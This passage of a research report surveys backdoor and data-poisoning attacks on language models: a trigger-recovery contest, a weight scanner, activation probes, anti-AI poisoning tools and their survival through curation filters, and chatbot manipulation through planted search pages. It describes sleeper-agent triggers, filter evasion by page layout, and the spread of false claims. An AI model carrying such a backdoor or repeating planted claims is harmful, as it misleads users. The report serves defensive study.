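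The contest received 12 valid entries. On a scale where adding no string scores 0% and adding the planted triggers scores 100%, the top three entries scored 91%, 84% and 65%. The seventh scored a little under half, and the last had no effect. The teams found only one planted trigger exactly, though the team that found it missed another by a single punctuation mark. For the model with that trigger, the winners submitted a string that worked better than the real trigger and shared no tokens with it.

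The two best teams narrowed the search by comparing the five models. A model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for every token. All five models started from the same weights, so a token was likely to belong to a trigger if its embedding in one model differed greatly from its embeddings in the others. For four of the models, this left the winning team with 33 to 62 candidate tokens out of 32,000.

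Rando and colleagues point out that a real defender is unlikely to have several copies of a model that differ only in their poison, as the contestants did. The contestants also knew that every model had a backdoor and what it did, and the organizers told them a month before the deadline that the triggers contained no spaces. The organizers had poisoned 25% of the preference data to make the backdoors strong, five times the share that Rando and Tramèr had needed for a reliable attack on any harmful request. The contest therefore shows that people can recover strong triggers under favourable conditions, though many contestants failed even then.

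### Recovering triggers from the weights

A scanner from Microsoft removes several of these advantages. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the defender has one model's weights but does not know the trigger, the planted behaviour, or whether there is a backdoor. The scanner relies on models' tendency to memorize parts of their training data.

It first gives the model only the part of the chat template that comes before a user's message. With nothing to answer, the model often produces text that resembles its fine-tuning examples, including the poisoned ones. The scanner repeats this with 510 different sampling settings and collects strings that recur in the results. It then places each candidate in front of a few ordinary questions and measures three things:

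- Attention, the weight that a model gives to other tokens as it processes each one. In the poisoned models, tokens in the question gave little weight to the trigger, as if the model processed the two separately.
- Entropy, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability of each possible next token. It falls towards zero when the model becomes nearly certain what to write, as it does when a trigger leads to a fixed phrase.
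- Divergence, which is how improbable the model's normal answer becomes once the candidate is in the prompt.

The scanner combines the three into one score and tests the ten best candidates on further questions. It reports a backdoor if a candidate makes the answers much more alike or at least doubles the share of code with security flaws.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They had poisoned 45 of these and downloaded the other two.

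| Planted behaviour | Model | Backdoors detected |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed hostile phrase | Gemma 3, 270 million | 5 of 6 |
| Fixed hostile phrase | Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 4 of 6 |
| Fixed hostile phrase | Phi-4-mini | 12 of 12 |
| Fixed hostile phrase | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 10 of 12 |
| Fixed hostile phrase | Phi-4-reasoning | 3 of 3 |
| Fixed hostile phrase | two downloaded models | 2 of 2 |
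| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 of 3 |
| Insecure code | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 2 of 3 |

The scanner found 36 of the 41 fixed-phrase backdoors, or 88%, and five of the six that produced insecure code. It worked on all three copies of a full reasoning model, whose long chains of thought did not hide this simple kind of backdoor. On the same fixed-phrase task, ICLScan, a 2025 method that uses in-context examples to look for backdoors, detected only 33% of the backdoors in Phi-4-mini and 42% of those in Llama, and it had to know the planted phrase to detect any.

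The scanner often doesn't need the exact trigger. In the smallest Gemma model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. Llama also responded to many partial triggers, while Phi-4-mini responded to fewer.

The scanner raised no false alarms on the 13 clean models, but with so few models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 21%. Even a much lower rate would matter to a site that wants to scan everything its users upload. If 10 of 10,000 models had backdoors and the scanner wrongly flagged just 1% of the rest, it would raise about 100 false alarms and make about nine real detections. Someone could check the alarms by looking at what each recovered string makes the model do, but that takes time.

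The scanner is of limited use for judging web poisoning, mainly because Bullwinkel and colleagues considered only backdoors from supervised fine-tuning. The method draws out text in the form of fine-tuning examples, and poison from a web page may not come out in that form. A model could also retain less of a few hundred pretraining documents after extensive post-training than of a small fine-tuning set on which the researchers trained it until it stopped improving. The experiments do not measure this difference.

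The memorization idea also requires the trigger to be a fixed string. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea on a backdoor that responded to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt, only one was related to the trigger, and it would not have set off the backdoor. The study's own detection method ranked this text second, but the texts ranked first and third were meaningless numbers and arithmetic, so a person searching for the trigger would have had nothing to show that the second text was the right clue.

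Someone who knows the planted behaviour may still be unable to find its trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known harmful action to a trigger defined by its meaning, such as the year being 2028. Their methods succeeded on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

Microsoft's announcement of the scanner, *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), says the scanner works best when the trigger leads to a fixed response and may miss other kinds of backdoor. It recommends using the scanner alongside other defences. The scanner needs the model's weights, so outside customers cannot use it on a model they reach only through an online service.

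### Watching the model in use

Some methods try to detect a backdoor when it activates. A linear probe is a simple classifier that estimates whether a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt, have some property. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, describes probes by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) that detected when a sleeper-agent model was about to misbehave. The researchers trained the probes without examples of the trigger or the harmful behaviour.

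Bullwinkel and colleagues object that such methods need prompts that activate the backdoor, which a defender normally lacks. This is a serious problem before release, since a probe has nothing to detect if no test contains the trigger, but less serious in use, when the attacker or an unlucky user supplies the trigger. A developer could run the probe on every prompt and stop the model when it raises an alarm. The probe would need a low false-alarm rate, since nearly all prompts to a public service are harmless.

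Once someone has found a trigger, the same kind of internal evidence may help to disable it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) compared triggered and ordinary prompts in models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, using harmless backdoors that switched the response to French or German. Some internal features separated the two kinds of prompt almost perfectly. Suppressing these features did not always stop the behaviour, because the features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the response. Intervening on other features did stop it.

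### The advantage of moving second

Souly and colleagues point out that the defender has the advantage of moving second, which is especially clear with web text. Someone who planted a page in 2024 could not have tested it against a scanner from 2026. The developer can run each new scanner on an old model and, if it finds a trigger, search the training data for the source.

After the model is released, however, the attacker can test the trigger with a few prompts, learn whether the attack worked, and choose when to use it. The developer does not know whether the model has a backdoor, and a clean scan rules out only the kinds of backdoor that the scanner can detect. Inspection also takes time and computing power for every model, including the great majority that nobody has poisoned.

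The defender acts after the attacker, and how much this helps depends partly on how the developer releases the model. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can watch for strange behaviour, block a trigger as soon as someone discovers it, and replace the model for all users at once, but its customers have to trust it to check for poisoning. If a company publishes the weights, anyone can scan them, but the company cannot recall copies already downloaded.

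## Poisoning attempts outside the laboratory

People outside research laboratories have tried to influence real AI systems by publishing misleading text. Some hope that future models will be trained on it. Others write a page for a chatbot's search tool to find, which changes the chatbot's answer but not the model's weights. News reports often confuse these two methods. The clearest successes so far have come through search.

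### Poison Fountain

Poison Fountain is a web service that generates faulty code and text to damage the models that train on them. Futurism, citing The Register, reported in January 2026 that the project had launched the week before. On its website, the project calls machine intelligence a threat to humanity and says it aims to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". An anonymous insider told The Register that the members work for major US AI companies, but Futurism does not confirm this.

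Poison Fountain relies on volunteers who own websites. They set their servers to recognize AI crawlers and pass the crawlers' requests to the service, which generates a new document for each one.

*Anti-AI in the Wild*, a 2026 study, looked at who takes part. It dates the service to December 2025 and attributes it to a single developer, who opened a Reddit forum for it in February 2026. By June the developer had announced 11 new versions of the generator and written more than half of the forum's posts. Across Reddit, 45 discussions mentioned the service, and in about 12 of them someone claimed to have deployed it. Most participants only promoted, discussed or questioned it.

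Data poisoning is also a small part of the wider protest. The researchers found 3,312 posts about concrete actions against AI in 25 Reddit communities, and only 151 concerned data poisoning. Posts about tools such as Nightshade, which alters pictures to disrupt image generators, were far more common, and the researchers counted them separately.

### Crawler traps

A crawler trap, or tarpit, generates an endless supply of linked pages to waste a crawler's time and bandwidth. The pages contain nonsense that could end up in training data, but a trap can achieve its main purpose without affecting any model.

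Nepenthes, released in January 2025, is the trap that attracted the most press attention. Its maker, who goes by Aaron, began planning it after Facebook's crawler made over 30 million requests to his site, according to Ars Technica's *AI haters build tarpits to trap and trick AI scrapers*. He wanted to give "teeth" to robots.txt, which crawlers are free to ignore. He tells users that crawlers can stay stuck in the maze for months. Nepenthes fills its pages with "Markov babble", text from a program that picks each word based on what tends to follow the preceding words in a sample of real writing. The phrases look plausible, but the whole page makes no sense.

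A similar program, iocaine, puts more emphasis on spoiling the data. According to *Poisoning scraperbots with iocaine* (Alden, 2026), the program's users hope to make the scraped text so much less useful that running the crawlers is no longer worthwhile.

Zhang and colleagues tested the claim about wasted time by crawling their own copy of iocaine and an ordinary site with similar pages. They reached the end of the ordinary site after 395 requests. In iocaine, each request revealed more than four new addresses on average, and 5,053 remained unvisited when the researchers stopped at 1,500 requests. A crawler without a limit would never finish, but developers can easily set one.

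### How much of it crawlers collected

Commercial developers don't publish what their crawlers collect, so Zhang and colleagues searched Common Crawl instead. They extracted 173 possible addresses from Reddit discussions and kept the eight that users had publicly identified as serving generated text. They downloaded every copy of these pages that Common Crawl had archived between January and June 2026 and checked its contents.

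| Source | Copies archived | Distinct documents |
|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain's own feed | 14 | 14 |
| The Nepenthes maze | 511 | 495 |
| A trap that a blogger built | 179 | 55 |
| The other five addresses | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 704 | 564 |

Nearly 88% of the distinct documents came from Nepenthes. Poison Fountain, the only one of the three designed primarily to poison data, contributed 14 in six months.

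The tools' developers ran all three addresses that Common Crawl had archived. The one independent Poison Fountain site on the list was not in the archive. Of the other four, one blocked AI crawlers, one needed a browser to display its content, one returned only "too many requests" errors, and one served ordinary blog pages. The researchers therefore found no evidence that volunteers have put any Poison Fountain text into Common Crawl, although they could check only disclosed addresses.

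The total of 564 certainly undercounts the generated text in the archive. Common Crawl also held 4,353 distinct documents of tool output from two sites run by iocaine's developer, which the researchers left out because no Reddit post had disclosed them. Other people may run traps without telling anyone.

Searching the archive for known poisoned text would not fill this gap. The researchers collected 2,000 Poison Fountain documents, and every error they had confirmed by hand appeared only once. The phrases that recurred were genuine, such as licence notices and the names of real programming functions, and also appear on many unpoisoned pages.

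### What cleaning removes

Archived text still has to pass a developer's filters. Reddit users disagreed about whether the output of these tools would pass. In 11 discussions someone claimed that it does, and in 16 someone expected the filters to remove it. Zhang and colleagues tested this on four public curation pipelines, and both sides were partly right.

Poison Fountain's code did best. Three annotators examined 164 samples and found at least one defect in 66.5% of them and found none in the rest. The defects included functions that don't exist, misuse of functions that do, false statements and broken logic. In one sample, the program stored an empty value whenever there was something to store. The study gives no comparable figure for genuine code, which also has bugs, so the 66.5% does not show how much worse the samples are than normal code.

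The researchers then ran the code through the filters published with StarCoder2, an open model for writing programs. These filters kept 93.6% of it, compared with 95.0% of unfiltered code from GitHub. Of the audited samples that passed, 65.2% were still defective.

But StarCoder2's developers took their code from repositories, not from web pages. Poison Fountain's code would reach this pipeline only if someone uploaded it to a site such as GitHub. At least one other tool automates such uploads, but Zhang and colleagues did not measure how much poisoned code repositories contain. The 93.6% is therefore the chance that poisoned code survives the filters once it is already in a repository.

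A language model could check for errors, but current ones are not very good at it. Six models received the same definitions that the human annotators had used, and the best agreed with the humans on 80% of the documents. A checker that called every document defective would have scored 68%, because that was the share of all the audited documents that were defective.

The text fared differently in each pipeline. The table includes C4, an older web dataset, alongside FineWeb and DCLM.

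| Kind of text | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Nepenthes, imitating web text | 6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| iocaine | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Unfiltered web pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |

Of the ordinary pages that passed the language filter, FineWeb kept 33.2% and C4 kept 46.8%. FineWeb kept a smaller share of Poison Fountain's text than of these pages, and C4 kept about the same share. The poison appears to survive better than ordinary pages when all of them are counted, mainly because only 28.1% were in English.

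FineWeb removed the poison mostly because of a single rule about the form of the text, not because the text was false. Much of Poison Fountain's output resembles technical documentation, and the rule removed genuine documentation even more often, so FineWeb kept only 0.3% of the genuine documentation. DCLM's quality classifier did not detect the errors either. When the researchers applied it alone, it accepted 42.6% of the Poison Fountain text and 11.2% of genuine English web pages. The poison's low survival rate in DCLM was therefore largely due to the rules that run before the classifier.

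A trap's page layout can matter as much as its words. Zhang and colleagues copied the layout of the blogger's trap and filled it with nonsense from their own generator. FineWeb's pipeline kept 16.4% of the pages in one version and 91.9% after a trivial formatting change. DCLM rejected every page in both versions. The researchers caution that this result may be specific to the 19th-century scientific prose their generator imitated.

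TechRadar argues that poisoning is hard because AI companies filter, clean and review their data. The experiments support this for most of the text from traps, which the public pipelines remove. But a filter that works by accident may stop working after a small change to the text or the filter. The researchers also tested three sets of poisoned examples that had changed models' behaviour in earlier studies, including the one by Rando and Tramèr. In every pipeline, the survival rates of the poisoned and clean versions differed by at most 6.4 percentage points. Attackers would normally put such examples into fine-tuning data rather than on the web, so this result does not show that the attacks would work from a web page.

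### One page in FineWeb

One page from the Nepenthes maze has reached a released training dataset, FineWeb. Common Crawl had archived 53 pages from the maze in four of its 2025 crawls. Zhang and colleagues searched the FineWeb data from two of these crawls, which held more than 443 million documents, and found one page from the maze, with a sentence about the Red Sox playing the Dutch. Its capture time matched Common Crawl's record to the second. FineWeb contains web text collected only up to June 2025, so it is too old to include the Poison Fountain documents.

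This result is consistent with the filtering tests. The two crawls held 36 pages from the maze, and the researchers' copy of FineWeb's pipeline kept 3.0% of archived Nepenthes pages, so about one page would be expected to pass. The agreement suggests that their copy works much like the original, although a single page can't confirm a rate.

The page was found because outsiders can search FineWeb. Any developer can also train on the dataset, so whatever gets into it affects even those who may never have crawled a website themselves. TechRadar makes the general point that polluting shared data usually hurts others besides the intended victim.

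### Whether these documents could harm a model

The 564 documents in Common Crawl do not show that attackers have passed the threshold for planting a backdoor. Souly and colleagues needed 250 documents to plant one, but the two counts are not comparable, for two reasons.

Souly and colleagues' documents reinforced one another because they all paired the same trigger with the same kind of response. The 564 documents have no common trigger or target behaviour. One page from Poison Fountain may misstate the version of a programming language and another may invent a baseball team, and learning one error does not reinforce the other. The pages from Nepenthes resemble the gibberish in a denial-of-service attack, but no trigger comes before the text, so a model has nothing in particular to associate with it.

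Another difference is that Souly and colleagues counted documents in the training data, whereas the 564 had only reached the archive. Cleaning would remove most of them. The researchers' copy of FineWeb's pipeline kept 3.0% of the archived Nepenthes pages and 69.1% of the pages from the blogger's trap. At those rates, about 15 of the 495 Nepenthes documents and 38 of the other 55 would remain, and Poison Fountain's four archived text documents would add one at most. That leaves roughly 50 unrelated documents out of the 564.

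Poison Fountain is better compared with poison meant to make a model worse at everything, since its operators say that is their aim. In the theory of Halder and colleagues, the damage from such poison grows with the square of its share of the data. A single page among 443 million would then have no detectable effect, and even thousands of pages would be a tiny share of a commercial corpus. Poison Fountain would need to spread much more widely to cause general damage, although a faulty example about obscure software could matter more if few other pages cover it.

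All of this is inference, because Zhang and colleagues did not train a model on the collected output. Researchers could test the effect directly by training one model with the documents and one without them, then comparing how well the two write code. They could also increase the amount of poison to find out when the damage becomes noticeable. Without such a test, both the project's claims and the sceptics' replies rest on experiments with other kinds of poison.

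### Influence through search

When a chatbot searches the web, the pages it retrieves go into the prompt, so someone who controls one of those pages can influence the answer immediately.

*I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*, a February 2026 BBC article by Thomas Germain, describes a harmless test of this. Germain told Scientific American, in *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, that he had received a tip that such manipulation was possible. He spent 20 minutes writing an article on his own website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs, and he put himself first, citing a championship that does not exist. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini app and the AI answers at the top of Google's search results were repeating his ranking, sometimes with a note that it might be a joke. Anthropic's chatbot Claude did not repeat it.

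In the part of his article that SoylentNews reposted, Germain explains that he aimed his test at chatbots' web searches, and that chatbots are more susceptible when they search the web than when they rely on training. Developers also cannot collect a page, clean it, train a model on it and release that model in a day. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) nevertheless quoted Germain's test in *Poisoning AI Training Data* as proof that creating a website is enough to poison training data.

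Germain also chose an easy subject. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* notes that Google's data show practically no interest in hot-dog-eating journalists, so one page could dominate the results. A false claim about a well-covered subject has to compete with many other pages. Still, Germain reports dozens of cases of people using similar methods to promote businesses or spread misinformation, including about health and personal finance. A search-marketing specialist told him that AI chatbots are easier to trick than Google was two or three years ago. Google replied that its ranking systems keep results "99% spam-free" and that it is working on the problem.

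The false ranking may not have lasted long. A week after Germain's report, a reader posted a comment on Schneier's blog quoting an answer he said came from Grok, xAI's chatbot. The answer named Germain as the champion but said he had made the story up, and mentioned the press coverage. If the quotation is genuine, the same kind of search that spread the claim also led to its correction once other people had written about it.

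The Pravda network, a large group of websites that republish pro-Russian material in many languages, is a more serious case. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from the network about a third of the time when asked about them. Some observers concluded that the network's purpose was to fill future training data with propaganda, which they called "LLM grooming". A study published later that year in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review* disputed this. The study found disinformation in only about 5% of the answers from four chatbots. It attributed the chatbots' references to the network mainly to a shortage of reliable pages on some subjects, which left the search tools with little else to find.

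The two percentages are hard to compare because the studies used different questions, and a test built around claims the network is known to spread should turn up more of those claims. Neither study compared a model trained on the network's articles with one trained without them, so neither could show that the articles had changed any model's weights. When a chatbot links to one of the network's pages, it has probably found the page by searching. An answer without a link is harder to interpret, since the claim could have come from training, from a search result the chatbot did not cite, or from another site that repeated it. Asking the same questions with search switched off would help separate these explanations.

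For someone who wants quick influence, targeting a chatbot's search results is much easier than poisoning its training data. A page has to rank well enough for the search tool to choose it, but it doesn't have to pass through data curation or keep its effect through months of later training. The author can ask the chatbot a question, see whether the page worked and revise it the same day. One page can also affect products from several companies at once, as Germain's did.

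Influence through search results, however, lasts only until the attacker's page disappears, a better page outranks it or the search company blocks the site. Chatbots also often cite their sources, so a suspicious user can read the page and judge it. Poisoned training data has none of these weaknesses, which makes it more attractive to an attacker who wants a lasting or hidden effect and can wait.

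The distinction can become less clear over time, because a page written for search tools may later enter a training set. A future model might learn about Germain's hot dogs from his article, but its training data would also include many articles explaining that he made up the contest.

### The record of known incidents

Neither Zhang and colleagues nor the news reports about Poison Fountain and the crawler traps document a case in which deliberately poisoned training data harmed a commercial language model. Almost 40% of the discussions on Poison Fountain's forum contain claims that the service works, but the study includes no evidence of damage to any particular model.

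The absence of public reports is weaker evidence against backdoors than against attacks that cause obvious damage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 20% chance that someone has planted a backdoor in a major model, and that if they had, there is a 10% chance that the public would have heard about it by now. Hearing nothing lowers the 20% only to about 18%. If the attack instead caused obvious damage that the public had an 80% chance of hearing about, hearing nothing would lower the 20% to about 5%.

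A backdoor is unlikely to become public because it stays inactive until its trigger appears, and an attacker who plans to use it has reason to keep it secret. Few outsiders can look for one, since commercial developers keep their training data, and often the weights, private. A company that found poisoned examples in its own data might also prefer not to disclose them.

The lack of reported attacks is better evidence against wide-ranging sabotage, since a model that suddenly wrote much worse code would disappoint millions of users, and its saboteurs would probably claim credit. A slight increase in errors, however, would look like an ordinary flaw, because language models already invent functions and make logical mistakes. To attribute the increase to poisoning, someone would have to trace the errors to particular documents or retrain the model without them, which only the developer could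 do.
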